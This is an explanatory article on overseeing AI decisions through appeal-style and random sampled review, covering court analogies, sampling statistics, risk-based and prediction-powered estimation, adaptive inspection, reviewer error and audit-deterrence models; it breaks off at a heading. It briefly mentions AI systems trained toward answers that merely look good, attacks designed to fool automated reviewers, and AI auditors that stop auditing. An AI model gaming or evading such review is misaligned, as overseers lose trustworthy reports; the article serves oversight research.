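# Appeal-style sampled review as a way to oversee AI decisions

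## What appeal-style review is and why it has been proposed for AI

Appeal-style review is a way of checking a large body of decisions by re-examining a few of them. Courts are a familiar example. The losing party may ask a higher court to review a trial judge's decision, and the higher court can replace it with its own. Most judgments are never reviewed. Legal scholars and AI researchers have recently suggested running AI systems in a similar way. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) made the suggestion most directly in *How AI can learn from the law*, proposing that the machine decide and that a human be brought in only when somebody asks for one.

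The *decider* is whoever makes the first decision, such as a trial judge, a claims officer at an insurer or an AI system. A *reviewer* is a person, a panel or another AI system that re-examines the decision and can change it. A *reversal* occurs when the reviewer replaces the first decision with a different one, and it is a *wrongful reversal* if the first decision was right. The *review rate* is the share of all decisions that reviewers examine.

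Suppose that an AI system makes a million decisions a day and its overseers can examine 300, or about one in 3,300 (0.03%). Suppose also that 1% of the decisions are wrong, which makes 10,000 errors a day. If the overseers choose their 300 at random and recognise every error they see, they will find about three. The rest are *silent errors*, wrong decisions that nobody appeals, flags or samples. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because at ten minutes a decision, examining everything would take about 167,000 hours a day, or about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

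If overseers chose so well that all 300 decisions they reviewed were errors, they would catch a hundred times as many errors as before, but 9,700 wrong decisions would still stand. Even perfect selection is therefore not enough on its own at this scale, and most of the benefit would have to come from review's effect on the decisions that nobody reviews.

Those numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of such output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

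Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of how limited or less capable overseers can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot fully check. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of AI advisers that warn users about manipulation, defines the term to cover both the volume of output and the difficulty of judging it. Appeal-style review mainly addresses volume, by showing overseers which decisions to examine. By itself, it does little to help an overseer who could not recognise a wrong answer even after studying it for an hour.

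### One case, three courts

US federal courts have three levels, or *tiers*. If a customer sues a car-rental company over hidden fees, a single district judge hears the witnesses, decides the facts and applies the law. If the judge finds for the company, the customer can appeal to a circuit court, where three judges must take the case. They do not hear the witnesses again. They decide questions of law afresh (*de novo* review) but overturn the trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. If the customer loses again, she can petition the Supreme Court, whose nine justices choose most of the cases they hear.

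Each level of the U.S. federal courts handles far fewer cases than the one below it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), the district courts took in 303,563 civil cases and 79,029 criminal defendants in the year to September 2025. The circuit courts received 32,204 civil and criminal appeals, roughly one for every twelve district court cases and defendants. This is not quite a review rate, since many cases settle before a judge decides anything. The Supreme Court received 3,856 filings in its 2024 Term and heard argument in 73 cases, about one in 53.

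The Supreme Court was even more selective in its latest full term. Supreme Court Report's *Questions presented*, an unofficial docket tracker, counts 4,134 petitions for the 2025 Term. Its companion page, *October Term 2025*, lists 57 argued cases that ended in a written opinion, or about one for every 73 petitions. Midway through the term, Buehler's *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low* (2026) reported that the Court would hear argument in fewer cases than in any term since the Civil War.

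Besides hearing argued cases, the Court also rules on emergency applications. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counts 133 such rulings by the full Court, which granted 21 of the applications. They skip the ordinary appeals process, and the Court sometimes decides them without giving reasons. So even the highest court does much of its reviewing quickly.

### Correcting errors and settling rules

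Appeal courts both correct errors and settle rules. If the customer should have won, the circuit court corrects the error by reversing the decision. When it decides what the law counts as a hidden fee, it also settles a rule that every district court beneath it must follow in every later case. *The Judicial Hierarchy* (Kastellec, 2017), a survey of research on the subject, treats this distinction as central to explaining how courts are organized. Trial courts find facts and resolve disputes, while the courts above them review the legal side of those decisions and make law in doing so.

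A reviewer who wants to correct errors should look for the decisions most likely to be wrong, while one who wants to settle rules should look for questions that keep coming up, even where the first decision was right. A court that hears one petition in 73 can correct few errors, so its influence has to come from the rules it sets.

The closest equivalent to a precedent in an AI system is a change to the model, its instructions or its training data, because such a change alters all later decisions. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" whose rulings would build up a body of case law. Developers would train models on those cases, and a model could cite the precedents it relied on so that people could check its reasoning. Another proposal would create internal courts at AI companies.

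Review catches errors and may also prevent them. *Deterrence* here means a fall in errors because the decider expects, or was trained under, a chance of review and a penalty. Federal judges are an interesting test of deterrence because the Supreme Court cannot cut their pay or threaten to dismiss them, and it reviews a tiny fraction of their work. Yet the studies that Kastellec surveys generally find that lower courts comply. One family of models explains this by assuming that judges dislike being reversed. Compliance alone does not confirm that assumption, because judges who agreed with the higher court would behave the same way.

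Other models assume that all judges want the same outcome and that errors are honest mistakes caused by too little time or information. Which kind of model fits an AI system affects how review should be designed. If the system errs because it lacks a fact, the remedy is to get that fact to a reviewer, but if training has pushed it towards answers that merely look good, the problem is closer to one of compliance.

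### What a designer has to choose

Four choices define an appeal-style review system: how to sample decisions, which events trigger a review, how deep the review goes and how many tiers of review there are.

The simplest form of sampling is *random review*, which selects decisions by chance. Reviewers spend most of their effort on decisions that were fine, but they get an unbiased picture of all the decisions, and a decider can't know that any class of decision is safe from inspection.

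*Triggered review* instead starts with an event, which may be an appeal, a warning score, or a report by the decider itself. An *appeal*, in this narrow sense, is a request from a party affected by the decision. Appeals are attractive because the losing party often knows things about the case that the judge does not, and Shavell's models of appeal depend on this. Machines can also trigger review. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a design for medical AI, agents pass a case upward based on fixed rules, the risk they assess, their own confidence, explicit flags, or the degree of consensus among them. The agents often requested a human when they were more confident. Cases that went to a person despite confidence above 0.90 did so mostly because the system had rated the risk as high or critical, so a trigger based on low confidence alone would have missed them.

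Designers can combine review before a decision takes effect with sampled review afterward. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system that rules on disputed health-insurance authorisations. It held six of eleven test cases for a human to check before the ruling took effect, including cases with a threat of neurological harm. It let the other five through to a queue from which reviewers sample 10%. Eleven cases are too few to show whether the system sorted them well.

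*Review depth* is how much of the case a reviewer examines, from a glance at the result to deciding the whole case afresh. For a given amount of staff time, deeper review means a lower review rate. The 300 ten-minute checks in the example above take fifty hours, which is enough time for only fifty one-hour reviews.

A second tier of reviewers can check the first and keep its rulings consistent, but this requires more staff and adds delay. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), an early proposal, suggests that a hierarchy of adjudicators judge whether AI systems respect human rights, with the number of levels adjusted to the caseload. Lower bodies could ask a higher one for guidance on a new principle, much as national courts refer questions to the European Court of Justice.

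### Humans only on appeal

The 2023 proposal by Cohen and colleagues is mostly about medicine. An AI system makes the initial decision, and anyone affected, such as a patient, relative, doctor or insurer, may then ask for a human to review it. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a review team inside the hospital or the company that runs the system, though the reviewers need not be a court.

Their main argument is that algorithms and people are good at different parts of a decision. Algorithms are more reliable at weighing the same measured factors across cases, and a human who joins in at the first stage can make the decision worse by introducing bias or misjudging an unfamiliar task. People are better at handling moral questions and unusual facts that no dataset contains, so they should be involved where these arise, which also saves expensive expert time. The authors add that appeals can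 reveal variables the model left out, and that people trust a process more when it gives them a voice.

Kidney allocation is their clearest example. An algorithm may sensibly factor in the distance between donor and recipient. But Hawaii is so far from the mainland that travel and waiting times are exceptional, and a reviewer might conclude that a patient there deserves a different outcome. Psychologists call such an exceptional fact a "broken-leg cue", after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts very well whether a professor will go to the movies but doesn't account for his having broken his leg that week.

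In embryo selection, patients may have a different reason to appeal. Young patients who can afford another cycle of treatment may be content to let an AI system make the final decision about which embryos to implant. An older patient with few eggs left may want to appeal to the embryologist because she has so much to lose, even if she has no evidence that the system was wrong. Such appeals usefully direct human attention to the decisions with the highest stakes, but they are a weaker guide to where the errors are.

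In the third example, a hospital readmission algorithm used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had cost less to treat in the data, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them at the same level of need. Cohen and colleagues suggest that human reviewers may spot this type of error more easily than a machine would. But they grant that it is hard to detect, since a single case may not reveal the bias, which emerges only when someone looks at many cases together. This is a serious qualification because the scheme's success then depends on enough of the right patients appealing and on someone collecting their appeals in one place.

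The article suggests borrowing other features from courts to deal with such problems. The depth of review could vary with the question: a reviewer would defer to the machine on whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, but would decide afresh whether the model is unfair. Specialised central teams could hear all appeals about one algorithm and develop norms for its developers. If appeals could overwhelm the reviewers, an organisation could charge a fee, penalise frivolous claims or let reviewers choose their cases. If only people with ample resources appeal, it could offer free assistants, similar to public defenders, or even pay people whose appeals succeed. Measures that discourage appeals work against those that encourage them, and the article says the right balance depends on context. Its argument rests on an analogy with courts, not on a trial of the process. The article also acknowledges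 that an appeal process may go unused, that sharing cases between hospitals raises unresolved questions of liability and privacy, and that there is little direct evidence comparing ways of involving humans.

### The difference from approving everything first

The usual alternative requires a human to review every decision before it takes effect, but these reviews can become so cursory that they check almost nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about the company's coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic also notes, and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

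*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments in which people were more accurate when they committed to a judgment before seeing a mistaken AI assessment than when they saw the assessment first. This is a further difficulty for both prior approval and appeal, since a reviewer on appeal normally also knows the first decision. One remedy would be to hide that decision until the reviewer has reached a view.

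Prior approval can prevent harm, whereas appeal comes too late for decisions that can't be undone, such as giving a kidney to the wrong patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which monitors a system's behavior over many tasks and then retrains or redesigns it. The paper accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. Appeal-style review therefore suits decisions that someone can still undo, or whose harm builds up slowly, and a hospital or company might well keep prior approval for the rest.

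### Where the comparison with courts may break

Trial judges make their mistakes more or less separately, but a single model used at a thousand hospitals can make the same mistake at all of them. Reversing one of those decisions leaves the others in place unless someone checks whether the error is part of a pattern. A reviewer who finds the common cause can correct thousands of decisions at once, which no appeal court can do by correcting a single judge's mistake. But the cause can be hard to find, because a flaw that affects ten of the million daily decisions would appear in a daily random sample of 300 only about once in eleven months.

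Courts also rely on appeals from losing parties who know they have lost, but many AI decisions have no such party. A patient whom an algorithm ranks too low may never learn about the ranking, and a claimant who receives money by mistake has no reason to complain. When an AI agent writes faulty code for a laboratory, there may be no losing party until something breaks. In such settings, something other than a loser's appeal has to trigger review, or cases have to be selected at random.

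The reviewer's competence also matters. In one of the models Kastellec describes, lower courts should follow higher ones because appellate judges have more time for each case and so decide better. But an AI system may be better at the task than the person who reviews it. More review could then mean more wrongful reversals, and a reviewer who defers to avoid them will let more real errors through.

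Finally, a judge may dread reversal because of its effect on their career and reputation among colleagues, but a model has neither. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which applies the economics of crime and punishment to AI training, avoids this problem by calling a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. Deterrence in this sense does not require fear. However, while a judge can read a reversal and adjust, a reversal can change what a model does next only if it reaches the model's training, instructions or working memory.

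Some evidence suggests that the prospect of a check can affect how AI agents behave. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports that when agents had to support their reports with structured claims, random spot-checks on a few of those claims kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did. Claims in a fixed format are much easier to check than most of what AI systems produce, so the result may not apply widely. The prospect of a check can also deter people, and in many organisations a person is still responsible for what the model does. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI-assisted research and question the staff responsible, without AI help, on whether they understand the work. They expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, and they cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the automation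 more thoroughly.

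## Statistics: what a sample of decisions can and cannot reveal

The overseers in the earlier example can examine 300 of the million decisions that an AI system makes each day. How much this tells them about the other 999,700 depends on how they pick the 300. If they pick at random, the calculation is short. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong. A randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − e, and all n decisions in a random sample are right with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore

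1 − (1 − e)^n.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewing a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one error. This calculation assumes for now that reviewers recognise every error they see.

Working backwards from the same formula gives the *rule of three*. If n random reviews turn up no errors, the overseers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 reviews, that limit is about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce no errors in the sample only 5% of the time, and a higher rate would do so even less often. The true rate could be zero or 0.9%, so the 1% figure is an upper limit and not an estimate.

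A run without errors is weak evidence when errors are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test of 520 prompts in which the model does nothing harmful. Someone who initially gave harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 prompts a 50% probability each would still give the higher rate a 43% probability after the test. Researchers can also mistake the effect of a small sample for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studied how language models behave when their tools occasionally fail, first used runs of up to 50 trials. At the three lowest failure rates, no tool failures occurred in 90 such runs. This was due to the small number of trials rather than the models, since even at the highest of those rates, 0.1%, 50 trials produce no failures 95% of the time.

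The overseers would need 300,000 random reviews, or 1,000 days' work, for a 95% chance of seeing a decision affected by a flaw that occurs in ten decisions per million. Common failures take far fewer reviews to find. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for staff, and calculate that if staff fail a quarter of them, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If staff fail 5% of them, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

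### One disaster or three hundred repetitions

Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of decisions. A single disastrous decision then has a 1% chance of being reviewed, however many other decisions the system makes. If the system makes the same mistake 300 times, the chance that reviewers miss every instance is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Random review is therefore a reasonable way to look for a flaw that a model repeats across many cases, but it will almost never stop a single catastrophe.

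A 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 mistakes only if decisions are drawn separately at random. Overseers might find it more convenient to pick one hospital in a hundred and review every decision there, which is also a 1% sample. But if all 300 mistakes happened at one hospital, this method would have only a 1% chance of including any of them. At the 0.03% review rate in the million-decision example, a mistake has to occur about 10,000 times before separate random draws have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

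### Why appeals cannot measure the error rate

An insurer's AI system denies 10,000 claims. Claimants appeal 1% of the denials, or 100, and reviewers overturn 80 of those. The reviewers have established that 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has examined the other 9,900. The error rate across all denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% (80 in 10,000), if the unexamined denials were all right, to 99.8% (9,980 in 10,000), if they were all wrong. The appeals don't establish that the system is wrong 80% of the time, as a critic might conclude, or only 0.8% of the time, as the insurer might reply.

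The overturn rate is hard to interpret because claimants choose whether to appeal. Some don't contest a wrong denial because the sum is small or they don't know they can appeal, while others contest a correct one because they have a lot at stake. The rate can change even when the system stays the same. Suppose 100 claimants appeal and 80 of the denials are overturned. If a new fee deterred the 20 claimants with weak cases, the overturn rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

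The choice of cases can also make a system look more accurate. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of one AI model sort questions to British prime ministers by topic, then kept only the questions on which all eight agreed. The main setup's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. An appeal body does the reverse by looking only at disputed cases, which will often make a system look worse.

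The insurer could estimate the error rate among unappealed denials by reviewing a random sample of 300. If reviewers found 15 of them wrong, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. Adding the 80 known errors puts the overall error rate for denials between about 4% and 9%. Without the sample, it could have been almost anything. Estimating the error rate among approved claims would require a separate sample.

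### Reviewing more where the risk is higher

*Stratified sampling* divides the decisions into groups and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each, so reviewers can check a larger share of the risky decisions.

Suppose a risk score sorts 10,000 decisions into 1,000 high-risk and 9,000 low-risk ones. The overseers don't know it, but 20% of the high-risk decisions and 1% of the low-risk ones are wrong, for a total of 200 + 90 = 290 errors, or 2.9%. The overseers can review only 300 decisions. They sample 100 high-risk decisions and find 20 errors, then sample 200 low-risk decisions and find 2.

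Dividing 22 errors by 300 reviews would give 7.3%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many risky cases. The correct method weights each reviewed case by the inverse of its selection probability. A high-risk decision had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each one reviewed stands for 10. A low-risk decision had a one-in-45 chance, so each one stands for 45. The estimate is then 20 × 10 + 2 × 45 = 290 errors, which is the right answer. (Real samples would scatter around it.)

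The overseers could divide their 300 reviews in other ways:

| How the 300 reviews are divided | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 9 | 1.0 percentage points |
| 100 high-risk, 200 low-risk | 22 | 0.7 points |
| 200 high-risk, 100 low-risk | 41 | 0.9 points |
| 300 high-risk, none low-risk | 60 | No estimate possible |

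The plan that finds the most errors can't measure the error rate, because it leaves 9,000 decisions unexamined. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive the best rule for measurement, which is to review each case with a probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of its prediction. In this example, a high-risk decision is twenty times as likely to be wrong, but because of the square root it should get only about four times the chance of review. Overseers who mainly want to fix errors would favor high-risk decisions more heavily.

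Even when all 300 reviews go to high-risk decisions, they catch only 60 of the 290 errors, or 21%. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the error rate among unreviewed cases: e × (1 − R)/(1 − b), where e is the overall error rate, R is the share of errors that reviewers catch and b is the review rate. At a review rate of 3%, the error rate falls only from 2.9% overall to 2.4% among unreviewed decisions.

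Overseers should also choose a risk score by how many errors it catches at the review rate they can sustain. Gulati and Wunder had language models judge their own answers to mathematics problems, and compared those judgments with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. At a review rate of 5%, the probe caught more of the errors in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. In one setting, it caught 9.3 points more even though the standard measure of ranking quality, which averages over every possible review rate, had shown no clear difference between the two scores.

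### The random floor

A risk score can miss whole classes of error that its designers did not foresee. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the 1% of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores uncovers half of the candidates whom the system harmed. Reviewing the top 5% uncovers only 55%, so the additional 4% of decisions contained about 5% of the harmed candidates, which is hardly better than chance. The study describes the rest of the queue as a tail that needs no review, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 45% of the harmed candidates were in it.

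Most of a system's errors can also be among the cases it did not flag. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by an AI model found 62 that the model had wrongly left unflagged and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. Reviewers who checked only flagged records would have missed all 62.

The remedy is a *random floor*, which gives every decision some chance of review even if no trigger selects it. Overseers learn about silent errors through this floor. Inverse weighting also depends on it, because no weight can make up for a group that had no chance of selection. A very small chance is also a problem, because one error found in a group sampled at one in 5,000 would add 5,000 errors to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore blend their risk-based rule with uniform random sampling, and give the two equal weight by default when cases arrive one at a time.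 Bodkin and colleagues likewise recommend choosing some audits at random or by strata, so that auditors can track trends.

### A few human verdicts and many AI verdicts

An AI reviewer can often examine every decision cheaply, but its verdicts will be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* adds up these verdicts and corrects the total with a small number of human verdicts.

Suppose an AI reviewer examines all 10,000 decisions and calls 4% of them wrong. Human reviewers then examine a random sample of 300. The AI reviewer had called 12 of these wrong, but the humans find only 9 wrong. The AI reviewer overstated the error rate in the sample by 3 in 300, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 decisions is 3%.

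Zrnic and Candès's *active inference* combines this correction with risk-based sampling. Their estimate of the error rate is the average, over all decisions, of

f + (Y − f) × ξ/π.

Here f is the AI reviewer's verdict (1 for wrong, 0 for right), Y is the human verdict, ξ is 1 if a human reviewed the case and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the overseers selected it. If every case has the same π, the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference. If f is always 0, the method reduces to the inverse weighting in the risk-score example. In tests on survey, census and protein data, it matched the precision of a classical random sample with, in the best case, less than a fifth of the labels. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several AI predictors with different costs.

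These methods help only if the AI reviewer is good. If it disagreed with the humans on 5 of the 300 cases, the standard error would be about 0.75 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the human verdicts alone. With 12 disagreements, it would be about 1.15 points, and the overseers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI reviewer. Newer versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor AI reviewer less weight. As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between AI and human scores, and considers an AI reviewer below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors, since at an error rate of 1%, fifteen random cases contain no error 86% of the time.

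Corrections like this can be large. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), AI labeled 19,405 publications, and a human checked a stratified sample of 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels. Based on that audit, the paper multiplied one of its main counts by 0.415, cutting it by more than half.

### Letting the record set the review rate

Factories have long adjusted how much they inspect according to the results so far. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan for goods on a production line. Inspectors check every item until they have seen a fixed number of good ones in a row, say 100. They then check only a random fraction, say 5%, and go back to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. With those settings, the average inspection rate is about 5.5% if one item in a thousand is defective, 13% if one in a hundred is, and 90% if one in twenty is. The international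 standard for inspecting batches, ISO 2859-1, has similar rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. A pilot of AI-written prescriptions in Utah also loosens review in stages.

When Dodge's plan called for full inspection, overseers of a system that makes a million decisions a day could not review every decision. They would have to slow or suspend the system, which may be the right response anyway.

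*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI decisions that come with confidence scores. Reviewers check every decision below a confidence threshold and a random sample, perhaps 2%, of those above it. The overseers set a target, for example that no more than 10% of errors escape review, and each error found moves the threshold. An error found in a spot-check raises it sharply, because at a 2% rate that error represents about 50, of which 49 went unseen. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, because the threshold had already sent that decision to review. With these numbers, one spot-check error raises the threshold as much as 440 errors found below it would lower it.

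Under this rule, a review that finds no error leaves the threshold unchanged. A variant limits the share of *all decisions* that are unreviewed errors. Its threshold drifts down with every decision until a spot-check finds an error, so a good record leads to lighter review. The difference matters when setting a target, because overseers who relied on random review alone would have to examine 90% of decisions to catch 90% of errors, however rare the errors were.

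The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but it can take many errors to become precise. With 2% spot-checks, the theorem allows a gap between the share of escaped errors and its target of at least 50 divided by the number of errors so far, so it can't guarantee a gap within one percentage point until there have been 5,000 errors. The method did better in practice. On 7,040 AI responses to unsafe requests, with confidence scores from a second AI system, the share of errors that escaped stayed close to the target. On a smaller set that included attacks designed to fool automated reviewers, two of the three versions slightly exceeded the target.

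A model update undermines all of these rules. Three hundred clean reviews put an upper limit on the error rate of the model that made those decisions, but its replacement may behave differently even if it is equally accurate overall. Yorke's eight setups all scored between 68.2% and 70.3%, but they disagreed about the topic of 24.3% of the questions. The share of outputs that a trigger flags can also change. When Yorke applied one confidence threshold to all eight setups, it flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of the outputs. Part of that spread came from reading the score before the model had reached its final answer, but an organisation could easily make the same mistake. In the LinkedIn audit, adding one rule about location cut the number of records wrongly left unflagged from 62 to 28 and raised the number wrongly flagged from 8 to 12.

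Gulati and Wunder advise revalidating a risk score whenever the model, the data or the way of running it changes. Overseers might also treat an update as Dodge treated a defect, by returning to heavier review until the new model has its own record. They can save some work by running previously reviewed cases through the new model, since the old verdict still applies wherever the answer is the same. Rerunning old cases won't show how the model handles kinds of cases that reviewers have never seen.

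### When the reviewers are wrong

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI reviewer that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 1% of decisions are wrong, it correctly rejects 0.7% of all decisions and mistakenly rejects 9.9%. The apparent error rate is therefore 10.6%, and more than nine in ten rejections are mistaken. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate is 25%, and above that the apparent rate is too low.

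A correction from medical screening, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, recovers the true rate if the reviewer's own error rates are known:

true error rate = (apparent error rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

Here the corrected rate is (10.6% − 10%)/0.6 = 1%. The correction removes the bias but increases the noise. With 300 reviews, the apparent rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, which becomes 3 points after the division, so overseers could not distinguish a true rate of 1% from zero or 6%.

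Reviewer mistakes also affect the other estimates. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, 300 reviews that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 1.4%, not 1%. In the insurance example, the 80 reversals might include wrongful ones and the 20 upheld denials might include errors, so even the range of 0.8% to 99.8% is too narrow. Inverse weighting multiplies false alarms too. In the risk-score example, each wrongful reversal of a low-risk decision would add 45 errors to the estimated total, and Lee and colleagues' reviewer would produce an estimate of about 12% when the true rate is 2.9%. Prediction-powered inference uses human verdicts to correct the AI reviewer's, so human mistakes carry over into its estimates.

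Adaptive rules respond to reviewers' mistakes as if the decider had made them. A reviewer who rejects 10% of good items would almost never pass 100 in a row, so Dodge's plan would stay at full inspection indefinitely. With a lenient reviewer, a bad system would get less review. Gibbs and colleagues assume the reviewer is always right and leave reviewer error to future work.

Overseers can measure a reviewer's error rates by comparing its verdicts with more reliable ones on a set of test cases. Lee and colleagues show that their correction, using these rates, still works when the mix of cases changes, provided that the reviewer's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. Fiedler scored reviewers on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology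 questions, one AI reviewer scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Reusing error rates measured on one model for the other could lead overseers to conclude confidently that the worse model is better. Overseers who update a model therefore have to retest its reviewers on the new model's decisions.

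## Models of random audit: when the threat of review changes behaviour

Sampling theory takes the decider's error rate as given, but a person who knows that a reviewer may open the file has a reason to take more care. Economists have modelled that reaction since the 1960s, mainly for crime, tax and safety inspections. In these models, an *audit* is a random review with a penalty attached.

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

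Suppose that a claims officer can skip a tedious check and so gain g, the value of the time saved. If an auditor opens the file, the officer loses that gain and pays a further penalty k. With an audit probability of a, skipping the check is worth, on average,

(1 − a) × g − a × k,

while doing the check is worth zero. An officer who cares only about the average therefore does the check when

a > g/(g + k).

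If the gain g is 10 and the penalty k is 90, the threshold review rate is 10%. Below that rate, the officer's best choice is always to skip, so a 9% review rate deters skipping no better than no review. At the 0.03% review rate in the million-decision example, the penalty would have to be about 33,300, more than 3,000 times the gain, to deter skipping.

Unreliable reviewers raise the audit probability needed to deter officers from skipping checks. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the skipped checks they audit and wrongly penalise 10% of the careful officers. If a is the audit probability, skipping is worth 10 − 70a and care is worth −9a, so a has to exceed about 16% for care to be the better choice. Wrongful penalties raise this threshold by making care less rewarding. Deterrence also works only on errors that the decider could avoid with more effort. An officer who tries hard and still misreads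 an ambiguous file will misread it whatever the penalty.

Overseers can deter cheating more strongly if finding one shortcut leads them to review all of the decider's other decisions. A decider who takes 10,000 shortcuts among a million decisions has a 95% chance that at least one turns up in a random sample of 300. If reviewers then find the rest and take back all the gains, the decider can expect to keep only about 5% of them, even with no further penalty. A decider who takes only 300 shortcuts would escape detection 91% of the time, so this policy discourages frequent cheating much more than occasional cheating.

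Becker also asked which mix of probability and penalty minimises the loss to society. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the penalty leaves the expected punishment unchanged and saves on police and courts. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. But if they enjoy risk, the chance of conviction deters them more than the penalty. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those findings are one reason to doubt that a huge penalty could make up for a review rate of 0.03%, and a second is that no employer could collect such a penalty.

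### When reviewers choose whether to audit

In Becker's calculation, the authorities simply set the audit probability. In practice, somebody has to keep doing the audits, and the *inspection game* adds that person's incentives to the model.

Suppose that each audit costs the reviewer m and that catching a shortcut brings a reward of b, perhaps a bonus or a better reputation. If the decider takes the shortcut in a share e of decisions, an audit earns e × b on average. Auditing is worthwhile only if e is above m/b. With m = 2 and b = 40, this threshold is 5%.

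If the reviewer always audits, the decider stops taking shortcuts. The audits then find nothing, so the reviewer stops auditing, and the shortcuts return. Neither side has a reason to change only when the decider takes the shortcut 5% of the time and the reviewer audits 10% of the time. At those rates, the reviewer does equally well by auditing or not auditing, and the decider does equally well by taking the shortcut or checking honestly. In general, the equilibrium audit probability is g/(g + k) and the equilibrium error share is m/b.

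If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, shortcuts lose money at the old audit rate, so deciders take fewer. Reviewers then find fewer errors and audit less, until the audit probability falls to 10/200, or 5%, and shortcuts break even again. The error share returns to 5%, where it started. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) reaches the same conclusion about crime.

This *paradox of penalties* arises because each side's behaviour has to keep the other side indifferent between its options. The penalty affects only the decider's payoffs, so it determines how often the reviewer audits. How often the decider errs depends instead on the reviewer's payoffs, which include the cost of an audit and the reward for a catch. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a "strategic incentive effect". The higher penalty has the benefit of halving the number of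 audits, but an organisation that wants fewer errors should make audits cheaper or reward catches more. Cutting the cost of an audit from 2 to 1 would halve the error share to 2.5%.

A review team that finds nothing for six months looks like a waste of money, and a manager may well give its staff other work. An AI reviewer that finds nothing may also stop auditing if its training rewards catches and penalises audits. Agarwal and colleagues recognised this risk when they jointly trained a solver and an auditor.

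### How far the paradox holds

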